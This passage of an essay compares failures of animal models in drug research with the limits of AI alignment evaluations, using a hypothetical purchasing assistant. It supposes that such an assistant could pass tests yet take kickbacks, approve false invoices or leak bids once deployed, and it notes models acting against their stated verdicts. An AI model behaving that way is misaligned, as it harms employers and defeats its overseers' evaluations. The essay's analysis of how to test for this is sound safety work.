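None of the gains in the re-tests was statistically significant. Chance explains the smaller of the earlier results fairly well, but it can't easily explain a 49% gain in groups of more than 20 mice. In that study the treated mice lived for 200 days on average, close to the 195 days of mice with fewer copies of the gene. The treated group may have included a batch of such mice, but this is a guess.

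When Scott and colleagues carefully re-tested the ALS drugs that are often described as working in mice and failing in patients, most of them did nothing for the mice either, so the results in mice and patients agreed. The exception is riluzole, which helps patients a little but made no measurable difference to the mice. Better experiments did not remove this error of omission.

### Inflammation

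After a serious infection, burn or injury, the immune system can overreact and damage the body's own organs. *Lost in Translation* (Johnson, 2021, Issues in Science and Technology) describes how 39 American researchers spent ten years studying which genes become more or less active in such patients. When they tried to publish, reviewers complained that the team had not shown the same response in mice. The team then compared the gene responses of mice and patients and found very little similarity.

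In the study, published in 2013, Seok and colleagues compared how about 5,000 human genes involved in inflammation and the corresponding mouse genes responded to burns, injuries and exposure to a bacterial toxin. *Inflammatory findings on species extrapolations*, a commentary on the study, calls the correlation "virtually absent". In 2015 Takao and Miyakawa re-analysed the same data and found a highly significant correlation. They wrote in their title that the mouse responses "greatly mimic" human disease, where Seok and colleagues had written "poorly mimic".

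The answer depends on which genes one counts. Seok and colleagues started from genes that changed significantly in patients and looked up their counterparts in mice, whether or not the mouse genes had responded. Takao and Miyakawa counted only genes that had changed significantly in both species.

A made-up example shows how this reverses the result. Suppose 1,000 genes change in patients. In mice, 150 of them change in the same direction, 50 change in the opposite direction and 800 don't respond. Because measurements are noisy, about half of those 800 will seem to change in the same direction as in patients. Across all 1,000 genes, 550 (150 + 400) will then match, or 55%, barely better than a coin toss. Among the 200 that respond in both species, 150 match, or 75%.

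Both percentages are correct, but they measure different things. The 55% describes how much of the human response the mouse reproduces. The 75% describes how reliably the genes that respond in mice change in the same direction as in humans, which is informative because the selection doesn't force them to agree. The lower figure is probably more useful for choosing drugs, since a drug may have to act on a gene that doesn't respond in a mouse. An agreement score also depends on which cases are counted. If a company leaves out every case on which its assistant declined to give a firm verdict, the score may rise a great deal without any change in the assistant.

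Weidner and colleagues, in *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research using gene set enrichment*, blamed the contradiction on subjective filtering of genes. Comparing one gene at a time requires a cutoff for what counts as a change, and researchers can set it where they like. Weidner and colleagues instead used a method that compares whole sets of related genes and needs no such cutoff. *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* summarises their conclusion as being that the data allow a comparison with people for some mouse models but not all. That seems the most sensible reading, because the mouse models also differ from one another. Gentile, Nacionales and colleagues (2014), in *Host Responses to Sepsis Vary in Different Low-Lethality Murine Models*, mention findings that mouse models of burns, injury and toxin exposure only weakly resemble one another.

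According to *Evidence-Based Translation for the Genomic Responses of Murine Models*, more than 150 clinical trials have tested treatments developed in animals on severely injured patients, and the treatments failed to suppress inflammation. Johnson thinks Seok's results help to explain those failures. The dispute about genes doesn't change the trial results, but the explanation is weaker if Takao and Miyakawa are right.

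### How often do animal results carry over?

These three cases were chosen because the treatments failed, so we can't tell from them how common failure is. Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, combined 122 reviews covering 367 treatments for 54 diseases. Of the 281 treatments first studied in animals more than ten years earlier, 50% had reached a study in people, 40% a randomised trial, and 5% approval.

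The approval rate was 20% for cancer, though only 15 of the treatments were for cancer. It was zero for the 16 treatments for mental illness and 1% for diseases of the heart and circulation, which here include stroke. This last group lowers the overall rate because it accounts for 166 of the 281 treatments. Roughly one in ten of the other treatments won approval.

The same paper also reports 86% "concordance" between positive results in animals and in clinical studies, and concludes that animal results may carry over more often than people had thought. Ineichen and colleagues looked at 62 treatments with at least five animal studies each. Overall, 79% of the animal studies and 62% of the clinical studies were positive. For each treatment, they compared the share of positive results in people with the share in animals, and the pooled ratio was 0.86. This does not mean that 86% of the treatments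 that worked in animals also worked in people.

A ratio like this can be high even if animal studies are bad at distinguishing good treatments from useless ones. Treatments that do better in people than in animals can offset those that do worse. And because about four in five animal studies are positive, there are few failures in animals to compare with results in people. Similarly, the purchasing assistant that approved of every act agreed with the panel 98% of the time because the panel disapproved of so few.

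Agreement can also be high because both sides are wrong in the same way. Early clinical studies are often small and have no control group, so they share many weaknesses with the animal experiments. In randomised trials, the share of positive results fell to 50%. Ineichen and colleagues think it more likely that the earlier evidence is unreliable than that strict trials and regulators reject many useful treatments. Melatonin and stem cells, for example, looked promising for stroke in animals and in early trials, yet neither has become standard care. An alignment evaluation and a pilot project could likewise agree because of shared flaws if one team designed both and used the same AI grader to score them.

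Also, for 49 treatments (31% of those with a clinical trial to compare), the first animal experiment appeared after the trial. Agreement in these cases can't show that anyone could have predicted the trial's result from animal experiments.

The main problem with the 5% figure is that it isn't the share of animal results that were right. Sueur (2026), in *The 5% Problem*, favours replacing animal experiments but warns that a treatment can also miss approval because of a lack of money, manufacturing difficulties or a badly designed trial. Ineichen and colleagues suspect that their sample overstates the success of animal research, since people may be more likely to review a field in which something has already succeeded. They also suggest comparing the rate with fields that hardly use animals, such as medical devices. Without such a comparison it is hard to say whether 5% is low, since it would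 look rather good if treatments chosen without animal experiments succeeded 1% of the time.

### Four causes of failure

Biased experiments and selective publication can make a useless treatment look effective in animals. A treatment that does help animals can still fail in patients if their condition has a different cause, or if they differ from the animals in age, health or when they are treated.

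Badly designed experiments explain most of the failures in ALS. They also explain some of the failures in stroke, as the gap between randomised and other studies of NXY-059 suggests. Better-run animal studies tend to find smaller effects, which is what one should see if a treatment does little for either species. These smaller effects bring the animal results closer to the results in patients, as happened with minocycline and creatine. Sueur instead takes them as a reason to doubt that quality is the main problem, since one might expect better-run studies to translate better. An alignment evaluation would be badly designed in the same way if developers could see the test cases while adjusting the system, or if the graders knew which system they were scoring and wanted it to pass. Too few test cases would add noise, as too few mice did.

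Selective publication makes the noise worse, since journals prefer positive results. Bath and colleagues found 15 studies of NXY-059, four of them unpublished, and the data showed signs of publication bias. If ten laboratories each test the same useless drug in a few mice, one or two may well see a benefit. A reader who sees only those papers will think the drug works, even if each laboratory was honest. An AI developer can create the same problem by running twenty evaluations, or one evaluation on twenty versions of a system, and reporting only the good scores.

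Treatments also failed because researchers often produce the condition in animals in a way that has little to do with how patients get it. The SOD1 mouse is ill because of a faulty gene, but faults in that gene account for only about 3% of human ALS. A drug that perfectly corrected the gene's effects might do nothing for the other 97%. Choosing a better animal model is hard because of the "extrapolator's circle", which Green describes in *Animal Models of Human Disease*. To pick an animal with the right cause, researchers would have to know the cause in people, which is often what they are using the animal to find out. An alignment evaluation has the same fault when the pressure to misbehave comes from a different source than it will in use. For instance, testers may order the purchasing assistant to falsify an invoice and see it refuse, but at work the pressure comes from a cost-cutting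 target, and nobody gives such an order.

Finally, patients are often older and sicker than the animals, and doctors treat them later. In SAINT II, 77% of the patients had a history of high blood pressure, compared with 7% of the animals in the NXY-059 studies. This probably mattered, since the drug reduced the area of dead brain tissue by 48% in animals with normal blood pressure but by only 18% in rats with high blood pressure. The animals also received the drug a median of 145 minutes after the stroke began, while patients waited 228 minutes on average. Bath and colleagues found a benefit in animals treated up to 180 minutes after the blockage, but the average patient got the drug later than that. Ineichen and colleagues cite a similar comparison for cardiac arrest, in which animals got the drug after about 9.5 minutes and people after about 19.4.

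SAINT II tested NXY-059 under conditions that the animal studies had not covered. An alignment evaluation has the same fault if it uses short, tidy cases with all the facts supplied, but the system then works for months with missing records and contradictory instructions. The NXY-059 case also shows that weak evidence can satisfy a checklist. The drug got a point for testing in "old or diseased" animals even though hardly any of the animals were sick, and a point for delayed treatment because the checklist required a delay of only one hour. A developer could likewise claim to have tested an AI system on long tasks after trying only a handful.

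These causes overlap, and the data rarely show how much each contributed, but they call for different checks. Testing more mice was enough for Scott and colleagues to discover that the ALS drugs didn't work in mice. But testing more rats with normal blood pressure, all treated within two hours of a stroke, could not have shown what NXY-059 does for a seventy-year-old with high blood pressure who reaches hospital much later.

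### Animal results that did carry over

Animal research has also had successes. Ineichen and colleagues credit it, at least in part, with two approved drugs for multiple sclerosis, mitoxantrone and glatiramer acetate. A third, natalizumab, worked well in both animals and patients, although the animal studies did not reveal a severe side effect. The review *Animal to human translation* (Leenaars and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of 101 articles that announced promising treatments or preventive measures based on animal data. Only 16 of these had reached clinical trials, but 12 of the 16 had a positive result. Another study in the same review compared six treatments in animals and people, and the results agreed for half of them.

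*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments for sudden injuries in small rodents, identified 83 drugs that had reached human trials and had a known outcome. Regulators had approved only three as new drugs for the condition tested in the rodents: palifermin, human growth hormone and a protein that stimulates bone growth. They had approved another four with caveats, and 29 for a different condition. The success rate depends largely on whether those 29 count as successes, because approval for a different condition evidently means a drug is safe enough to use but doesn't confirm the rodent results.

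Few defenders of animal experiments claim more than a limited role for them. Sueur read 86 works that cite Ineichen and colleagues and classed ten as defences of animal experiments. None of the ten defends current practice unconditionally, and most argue for using animals in a particular field or for a particular purpose. One example is intensive care, where a failure in one organ affects the others in ways that cells in a dish can't reproduce.

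Tissue plasminogen activator (t-PA), a drug that dissolves clots, is now an established treatment for stroke. It helped the animals in 52 of the 101 comparisons that O'Collins and colleagues collected and harmed them in 11. On average, it reduced the dead area by only 4%, against 43% for NXY-059. One hamster study, in which the damage increased by 1,250%, probably lowered t-PA's average considerably, but without it the average would still be about 19%. A researcher ranking the two drugs by their results in animals would therefore have wrongly preferred NXY-059.

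The average combines kinds of experiment that give different results. O'Collins and colleagues note that clot-dissolving drugs like t-PA tend to do better in animals whose stroke comes from a clot than in animals whose artery the researcher has blocked with a thread. This is expected, since the drugs can't dissolve a thread.

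## Why did animal tests miss drugs that harmed people?

Some drugs looked safe in animals and then injured or killed people. An AI system that passes its alignment evaluations and then misbehaves in deployment is more like these drugs than like the stroke and ALS drugs, which looked useful in animals but failed to help patients.

### TGN1412

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy young men in London took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. It attaches to CD28, a receptor on the immune system's T cells. A T cell normally becomes active only after another receptor binds to a target, but TGN1412 could activate the cell through CD28 alone.

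*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) is an account of the trial by the doctors who treated the men. Six men received 0.1 milligrams of the drug per kilogram of body weight and two received salt water, with the infusions ten minutes apart. Headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after the drug was infused, so most or all of the men had received their dose before anyone fell ill. Within an hour, the typical level of one inflammatory protein in their blood had risen from about 3 to 1,760 picograms per millilitre. By the next morning, all six were in intensive care with failing lungs and kidneys. They all survived, though two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days, and one of them had patches of dead tissue on his fingers and toes. Regulators found no contamination or dosing error.

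The animal tests had shown no sign of this. Researchers had tested the drug in monkeys at 5 to 50 milligrams per kilogram, according to *TGN1412*, a history of the drug. The men received between a fiftieth and a five-hundredth of what the monkeys had tolerated. In animals the drug had briefly raised the number of lymphocytes, the white blood cells that include T cells, but in the men that number fell by about 97% within eight hours.

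The researchers had picked monkeys because the part of CD28 that the antibody attaches to is the same in monkeys and people. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* later confirmed the exact match in 25 monkeys and found that the antibody attached equally well to monkey and human T cells. But the monkey cells did not respond with the rise in calcium that signals activation.

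The usual explanation is that effector memory T cells, which have met an infection before and react quickly to the next one, carry the CD28 receptor in people but have lost it in cynomolgus monkeys, one of the species tested. The antibody therefore could not activate these cells in the monkeys. *Living in LALA land?*, a history of antibody engineering, adds that activation also required the antibody's stem to bind to other cells. Researchers seem to have underestimated this requirement, so the usual explanation may be incomplete.

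Tests on human cells could have revealed the danger, but only if they were done the right way. *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412* describes how researchers reproduced the reaction in human white blood cells by fixing the antibody to a surface. They concluded that the volunteers had received close to the dose with the greatest effect on the immune system. The apparent 500-fold safety margin was based on tests in an animal that could not have the reaction at any dose.

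### Fialuridine

In 1993, 15 people with hepatitis B began a planned six-month course of fialuridine, an antiviral drug. Peltz and Glenn's *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice* describes the first eight weeks as promising, with much less virus and very few side effects. By week 13 the researchers had stopped the trial. Seven patients had liver failure. Five died, and two survived after emergency liver transplants.

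Mice, rats, dogs and monkeys had shown no liver damage at up to 1,000 times the human dose, according to *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models*. *2′-Fluorinated nucleoside chemistry for new drug discovery* describes an earlier study in which 67 patients took the drug for two to four weeks, also without apparent harm to the liver. Three of them died of liver disease within six months and one of pancreatitis, but researchers did not suspect the drug until after the 1993 trial.

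The harm is delayed because fialuridine interferes with the copying of DNA in mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. The cell can keep working for a while with the mitochondria it has, but it fails as they deteriorate. In *The utility of a differentiated preclinical liver model, HepaRG cells*, human liver cells showed this damage only after two weeks of dosing.

Longer animal tests would probably have missed the harm too. Monkeys had taken a closely related compound for 90 days, about as long as the fatal trial lasted, with no significant changes. A transporter protein carries the drug into human mitochondria, but *An Engineered Protein-Based Building Block (Albumin Methacryloyl)* reports that rodent mitochondria lack it. This is one likely reason rodents were unharmed. It fits the finding that human liver cells are at least 20 times as sensitive to the drug as rat liver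 cells, and Peltz and Glenn's finding that mice with transplanted human liver cells develop liver failure when given the drug. The missing protein doesn't explain why the dogs and monkeys stayed healthy.

Fialuridine also weakens the argument that AI tests are safer than animal tests because a company can test the same system it will use. The study gave the drug itself to 67 human patients and was still too short. Similarly, if the purchasing assistant keeps notes from one order to the next, it could do well in a two-week pilot and badly in the third month, once the notes contain enough mistakes, or enough persuasive messages from suppliers, to change its decisions.

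### Thalidomide

Thalidomide went on sale in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Thousands of children were born with missing or shortened limbs. The first failure was that nobody had looked for this harm in pregnant animals. There is no good evidence that the manufacturer ran such tests before selling the drug, though it is often cited as one that passed its animal tests.

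Testing thalidomide on pregnant animals might not have revealed the danger, depending on the species. *Comparative Genomics Identifies Putative Interspecies Mechanisms Underlying Crbn-Sall4-Linked Thalidomide Embryopathy* reports that a dose of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram can harm a human embryo, whereas mice showed none of the typical malformations at 4,000. Rats don't develop them either, but rabbits do. A manufacturer that had tested only pregnant mice and rats would have seen none of these malformations and sold the drug anyway.

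In people, thalidomide causes a protein called cereblon to mark another protein, SALL4, for destruction, and a shortage of SALL4 disrupts limb growth. *Thalidomide promotes degradation of SALL4, a transcription factor* (Donovan et al., 2018) explains that rodents resist the drug because their versions of both proteins differ slightly from the human ones. One difference is a single amino acid, number 388 in cereblon. Changing it to the human version in mice is not enough to make them vulnerable, according to *Unlocking a dark past*, because their SALL4 differs as well. Either difference can protect an animal, although zebrafish and chickens have the protective amino acid in cereblon and still develop malformed fins or limbs.

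### Why broad similarity is not enough

Researchers test drugs on monkeys because monkeys resemble people in most of the ways that matter for most drugs. But a drug may cause harm through a single mechanism, and if monkeys lack that mechanism, the other similarities are irrelevant. The test won't reveal this, because a monkey that can't have the reaction looks the same as one given a harmless drug.

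The same could be true of the purchasing assistant. Buyers refuse kickbacks partly because they think kickbacks are wrong and partly because they could lose their jobs or go to prison. Fear of punishment restrains even people with poor moral judgement. An assistant might match the panel's verdicts on all 3,000 cases and have nothing that corresponds to this fear. The verdicts wouldn't reveal its absence, because judging someone else's conduct puts nobody at risk.

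### How often do toxic effects match?

Olson, Betton and colleagues (2000), in *Concordance of the Toxicity of Pharmaceuticals in Humans and in Animals*, measured how often animal tests had given warning of harm to people. Twelve drug companies reported 221 serious toxic effects that they had seen in people during the development of 150 drugs. An effect counted if, for example, it ended the drug's development or limited the dose. For 71% of the effects, at least one animal species had shown harm in the same organ system. Non-rodents, mostly dogs, had shown such harm for 63% of the effects, and rodents for 43%.

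Effects in animals and people matched most often for the blood (91%) and least often for the skin (5 of 14 cases). The definition of a match was generous, since diarrhoea in a dog might count as matching nausea in a person. Low doses don't explain most of the misses, because about 90% of the animal studies that missed an effect used doses high enough to make the animals ill in some other way.

Rare reactions are much harder to detect. Olson and colleagues cite a review of drugs withdrawn from sale, in which only 6 of 114 toxic effects had a counterpart in animals. Results for cancer are also weak. *Animal to human translation* describes a study in which tests in rats and mice agreed with the human evidence for 146 of 287 drugs, or about half.

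The 71% is the sensitivity, the share of harmful drugs for which animals give a warning. It can't show how useful a warning is, because Olson and colleagues collected only drugs that had harmed people. If animals fell ill on every drug, harmful or not, sensitivity would be 100% and the test would be useless. Judging a warning also requires the specificity, the share of harmless drugs that leave the animals unharmed.

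### What a clean result is worth

Monticello, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Current nonclinical testing paradigm enables safe entry to First-In-Human clinical trials*, estimated both for 182 drugs by comparing animal studies with early human trials. Sensitivity was 48% and specificity 84%. Two likelihood ratios follow from these figures:

LR+ = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.48 / 0.16 = 3.0

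LR− = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity = 0.52 / 0.84 = 0.62

To update the odds that a drug is harmful, one multiplies them by LR+ if the animals fell ill, or by LR− if they stayed well. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. With these ratios, harm in animals triples the odds, while a clean result reduces them by a little over a third.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 drugs would cause a particular kind of harm in people, which is about the rate that the study's figures imply. The animal tests would sort them like this:

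| | Harmful to people | Harmless to people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals harmed | 96 | 128 | 224 |
| Animals unharmed | 104 | 672 | 776 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Before the animal test, the chance that a drug is harmful to people is 20%. If the drug harms the animals, the chance rises to 43% (96 in 224). If it doesn't, the chance falls to 13% (104 in 776). More than half of the drugs that are harmful to people pass the test.

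Monticello and colleagues stress that 86% of clean results were correct, and conclude that an absence of toxicity in animals "strongly predicts a similar outcome in the clinic". Bailey and Balls (2019), in *Recent efforts to elucidate the scientific validity of animal-based drug tests*, object that the 86% is high mostly because few of the drugs were harmful. In the example, someone who declared every drug safe without testing any would be right 80% of the time. Bailey and Balls calculate from their own data that if a drug has a 70% chance of being safe, a clean test raises that chance to only 74%. With Monticello's figures, it would rise to 79%.

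Both groups have a stake in the answer, since Bailey works for an organisation that opposes animal testing and many of Monticello's co-authors work for drug companies. Bailey and Balls are right that "86% correct" greatly overstates how reassuring a clean result is, but cutting the risk by a third is still worthwhile. The amount of reassurance also depends on the starting risk. If half of the 1,000 drugs were harmful, 38% of those with a clean result would still be harmful. Nobody knows what share of new AI systems would misbehave in a job like purchasing, so even with a well-studied alignment evaluation, we couldn't calculate how likely a system that passes is to behave well.

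Larger studies find the same imbalance. *An Analysis of the Use of Animal Models in Predicting Human Toxicology* (Bailey, Thew and Balls, 2014) covered 2,366 drugs. It inverted LR−, so a higher number means a more informative clean result and 1 means an uninformative one. For rats, the median ratio was 253 for a toxic finding and 1.82 for a clean one. For dogs, the medians were 28 and 1.10. *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans* (Liu and Fan, 2026) covered 7,565 drugs and found that the ratio for a clean result was close to 1 for most organ systems.

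The ratios for toxic findings range from 3 to 253 largely because the studies define a match differently. Monticello and colleagues used broad organ categories, whereas Bailey and colleagues mostly used specific effects, many of them rare. If a test detects 20% of the drugs that cause a rare effect and gives a false alarm for one harmless drug in a thousand, its LR+ is 200. But it misses 80% of the drugs that cause the effect, so the upside-down ratio for a clean result is only 1.25. A clean result from such a test is therefore weak evidence that a drug is safe, even though a toxic finding is strong evidence of harm.

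Poor records may explain some of the weakness of clean animal results as evidence that a drug is safe for people. Liu and Fan's data don't distinguish effects that were absent in animals from effects that nobody looked for or reported. If animals had an effect that went unrecorded, it is wrongly counted as a miss.

### The missing record of rejected drugs

Companies rarely give people a drug that has badly harmed animals. This is sensible, but it means that nobody learns how many of those drugs would have been safe. Animal tests' false alarms therefore mostly go uncounted, as do the dangerous drugs they rightly stopped. Filipova, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Six decades of evidence*, call this the "preclinical survivor limitation" and point out that the missing drugs don't prove that the tests rejected the right ones. Nor do they prove that the tests rejected the wrong ones. TGN1412 and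 fialuridine are on record because they passed animal tests and went on to harm people, but there is no similar record of drugs that would have killed patients if they hadn't been dropped for killing dogs.

The gap also distorts the likelihood ratios. Suppose companies gave people all 776 drugs in the table with clean results, but only a tenth of the 224 that had harmed animals. That tenth would include about 10 drugs that harm people and 13 that don't. The record would then contain 114 drugs that harm people, and animals would have given a warning for only 10 of them. Sensitivity would appear to be 9% instead of 48%, and the upside-down ratio for a clean result would fall from 1.6 to about 1.1. The test would look almost worthless, even though a clean result really lowers the risk of harm by a third.

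This is a problem for Bailey and Balls, who prefer likelihood ratios because they don't depend on how common harmful drugs are, but the ratios do depend on which drugs are later given to people. The share of clean results that are correct doesn't change in this example, since all 776 drugs are still in the record. A database of approved drugs also has a bias in the other direction, because it leaves out drugs that passed animal tests but did so much harm in human trials that they never reached the market. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

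AI developers create a similar gap. When a system fails an alignment evaluation, the developer usually retrains and retests it instead of deploying the version that failed. Nobody finds out whether that version would have behaved badly, and nearly all the records of how systems behave after deployment come from ones that passed.

Retraining adds a difficulty that discarding a drug does not, because the system that passes has been changed in response to the test. If a chemist altered a drug until mice tolerated it, the drug might be safe for people, or only for mice. Likewise, retraining might remove the assistant's willingness to take kickbacks, or only its willingness to approve of them in cases like those in the test.

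But the gap is easier to fill for AI than for drugs. A company can't ethically give patients a drug that killed the dogs, but it can keep the version of the assistant that failed and run it alongside the version that passed, on copies of old orders with no real money. If both behave equally well, the failed test may have been a false alarm, and if both behave equally badly, passing the test was weak evidence of good behaviour.

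## Under what conditions does agreement carry beyond the cases tested?

Animal results sometimes carry over to patients, as they did for natalizumab, so the failures don't rule out all inference beyond a test. But the company needs a reason to expect its purchasing assistant to keep agreeing with people once it is in use. The test may have covered the cases that come up in purchasing. Whatever produced the good verdicts in the test may also operate on the job. Or the test may have a record of predicting behaviour correctly, whether or not anyone knows why. Each of these reasons depends on an assumption that the company can't confirm from the agreement score.

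### Coverage

Suppose that none of the assistant's 300 mismatches with the panel was serious. It was sometimes too hard on noisy neighbours, but it never approved of a fraud. If its true rate of serious disagreement is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 3,000 cases and a rate of one in a thousand, that chance is about 5%, which is why one in a thousand is the 95% limit given earlier. For n cases, the limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

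*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting operations without a death or complication. After 100 operations with no complications, the risk of one could still be as high as 3%.

The limit covers only new cases from the same source. To apply it to purchasing, the company has to put numbers on how the two sets of cases differ. Let d be the share of purchasing cases that are of kinds the test could never have drawn. Among the rest, suppose that no case is more than w times as common in purchasing as in the test. Then:

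rate in use ≤ w × (3/n) + d

At worst, all of the assistant's errors on cases the test could have drawn fall on those that became w times as common, which multiplies the error rate by w. The test provides no information about cases it could not have drawn, so the bound assumes that the assistant gets all of them wrong.

If gifts from suppliers appear in one in 500 test cases but one in 50 orders, w must be at least 10. With w = 10, d = 5% and n = 3,000, the limit is 10 × 0.1% + 5% = 6%. Five of those six percentage points come from kinds of cases that the test never sampled. Testing 30,000 cases from the same source would lower the limit only to 5.1%. If the company instead found and tested most of the missing kinds, reducing d to 1%, and the assistant made no serious errors on them, the limit would fall to about 2%.

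The 6% is an upper limit and a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious 95% limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions. Suppose one assistant makes no serious errors in 300 cases and another makes none in 3,000. Their limits are 1% and 0.1%, but this doesn't show that the first is ten times as risky, since neither has made a serious error. The paper recommends starting from what one already believes about the rate and updating it. This is hard for a new AI system because, with little prior knowledge, the answer depends on how one expresses ignorance. Two standard ways of doing so put the expected error rate after 3,000 cases without a serious error at about 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 6,000.

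The company also has to estimate w and d. It could sort last year's orders into kinds and draw 300 orders at random. If the test included every kind in that sample, the 3/n rule puts d below 1%. But this works only if the company has sorted the orders sensibly. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written passages, makes a related point about a simpler bound. After a shift, the rate of false alarms is at most the old rate plus the distance between the old and new documents. That distance is the largest difference between the two sources in the probability of any group of documents. A small sample from use can't establish it without assumptions about the documents. The simpler bound can also be much looser. In the purchasing example, the distance could be as high as 90%, giving a limit of about 91% instead of 6%.

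It also matters whether the test cases are independent. If the 3,000 cases are really 300 stories in ten versions each, the effective number of cases may be closer to 300, which would raise the limit for purchasing to 15%. Long tasks cause the same problem, because each order affects the next. The natural unit is then a whole year of purchasing, and after 30 simulated years without a serious error, the chance of one in the next year could still be as high as roughly 10%.

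Anyone who wants to exploit the assistant can make w very large. If a supplier discovers wording that makes the assistant approve false invoices, a case that was one in a million in the test may become one in a hundred at work. Then w is 10,000, and the formula gives a figure above 100%, so it sets no useful limit.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the company tested one system on a number of cases it had fixed in advance. Developers often test until they find a failure, try to fix it, and start again. Suppose the fixes do nothing and the true failure rate stays at one in a thousand. Each run of 3,000 cases has a 5% chance of producing no failures, so after 14 runs there is a more than 50% chance that at least one run has produced none.

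Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, give a bound on the chance that the next run will contain a new kind of failure. They focus on new kinds because developers can fix or prepare for those they have already seen. The bound holds at every point in the testing at once, so developers can check it as often as they like and stop when the results look good enough. The classic estimate of the same chance, the Good-Turing estimate, is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once divided by the number of runs. If 12 kinds appeared exactly once each in 3,000 runs, the estimate is 0.4%. On records of real coding sessions, Li and colleagues got a tighter bound than the Good-Turing method gave, even when that method made no allowance for repeated checking. Their basic method uses test inputs from the same distribution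 as real use. An extension handles differences between the two distributions, but only if the developer knows what they are.

Choosing the best of several versions similarly weakens what a test can show. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of rules for when to accept an image classifier's answer, needed at least 171 accepted cases without an error to show that the error rate was below 5%. A single rule chosen in advance would have needed only 59, but the study had to divide its allowance for chance results among 315 comparisons. For the company, picking the best of 20 versions of the assistant roughly doubles the limit within the tested range, from 0.1% to 0.2%, which is a modest increase if the company counts all 20.

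The assumption most likely to fail is that the assistant responds to cases at work as it did to cases in the test. A story about a buyer who takes a kickback and a real email that offers one count as the same kind of case only if the assistant treats them alike. If they count as different, nothing in the test resembled the job, d is 100%, and the bound is useless. The 5% figure therefore depends on an assumption about how the assistant works.

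### Shared cause

The coverage bound treats every unsampled case as a complete unknown. The company could infer more about those cases if it knew why the assistant answered well. If the assistant condemned kickbacks because it recognised them as a way of cheating the employer, it will probably recognise unfamiliar kinds of cheating too. This assumes that whatever produced the good verdicts also operates while the assistant is working and determines what it does.

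A company would find it hard to learn this without first watching the assistant at work, and after that it would no longer need the test. This problem, called the extrapolator's circle, also makes it hard to choose a good animal model. The philosopher Daniel Steel discusses it at length in the 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*.

One response is to assume that results carry over unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, objects that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least. A company that had never looked for differences between the test and the job would know of no reason to doubt its results, so it could assume they carry over. *Models and mechanisms*, a paper on animal research, sets a stricter standard. Any account of extrapolation should explain both how an inference can be justified when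 the stand-in and the target differ in ways that matter, and how anyone with limited information about the target can know that the stand-in is suitable.

Steel proposes "comparative process tracing". Researchers work out the steps of the process in the stand-in, then compare it with the target only at the steps where the two are likely to differ. Comparing a late step that every effect must pass through is especially useful, because any earlier difference that matters should show up there.

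Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. It causes cancer in rats, but researchers did not find this in mice. People exposed to it have more liver cancer, but many of them also have hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. Researchers couldn't ethically give aflatoxin to people, so they compared the steps by which it might cause cancer in each species. The body converts aflatoxin into another substance in much the same way in all three. Mice then neutralise that substance very effectively, but rats and people do not. In rats, the substance binds to DNA, and the affected cells have unusually many mutations of a particular type, which researchers also found in human cells in a dish. Steel concludes that the rat was a better guide to people than the mouse.

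The assistant might also handle a kickback in several steps. It would notice the offer, recognise it as a kickback, weigh it against its instructions to save money, and then place the order or refuse. Its behaviour seems most likely to differ from the moral test at the weighing step, because it had no savings target in that test. The company could check this by setting such a target, sending the assistant some tempting offers and looking at the orders it tries to place, without having to observe a whole year of real purchasing.

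Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, argue that Steel doesn't escape the circle, because researchers had to study people or human cells to show that people process aflatoxin as rats do, and those studies made the rat experiments redundant. Howick and colleagues also object that some of the human evidence came from laboratory samples and didn't measure patients' health. The second objection weakens the first, because the rat experiments could still add evidence about tumours that the samples couldn't provide.

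Their warning about missed mechanisms is harder to answer. Doctors once expected drugs that suppress extra heartbeats to prevent sudden deaths after a heart attack. In a trial of 1,827 patients, researchers stopped the drugs after ten months. Of the patients taking either of two of the drugs, 4.5% had died of an irregular heartbeat or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those taking a placebo. The drugs had caused harm in a way the theory left out. The company could make the same mistake by checking only the orders and payments, because the assistant could leak one supplier's bid to another by email even if it never paid a false invoice.

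Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, points out that aflatoxin was an unusually easy case, because people had already been eating it and some had already fallen ill. Steel's method helped to explain something that had happened, and predicting the effect of something new is harder. Suppose that free bed nets reduce malaria in one region, and a charity wants to know whether they would do so in another. The nets work only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people use them for fishing. Before anyone in the new region has a net, there are no figures on how people there use them. Similarly, a company that has never deployed its assistant has no figures on how people use it.

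Khosrowi suggests studying parts of the process separately. Researchers could expose local mosquitoes to the insecticide and ask residents what they would do with a net. Similarly, the company can test how the assistant handles offers in a copy of its workplace. It can also ask the assistant what it would do, but the answer is weaker evidence. Khosrowi warns that people's reports of their future behaviour are often unreliable. Some language models also act against their own stated verdicts.

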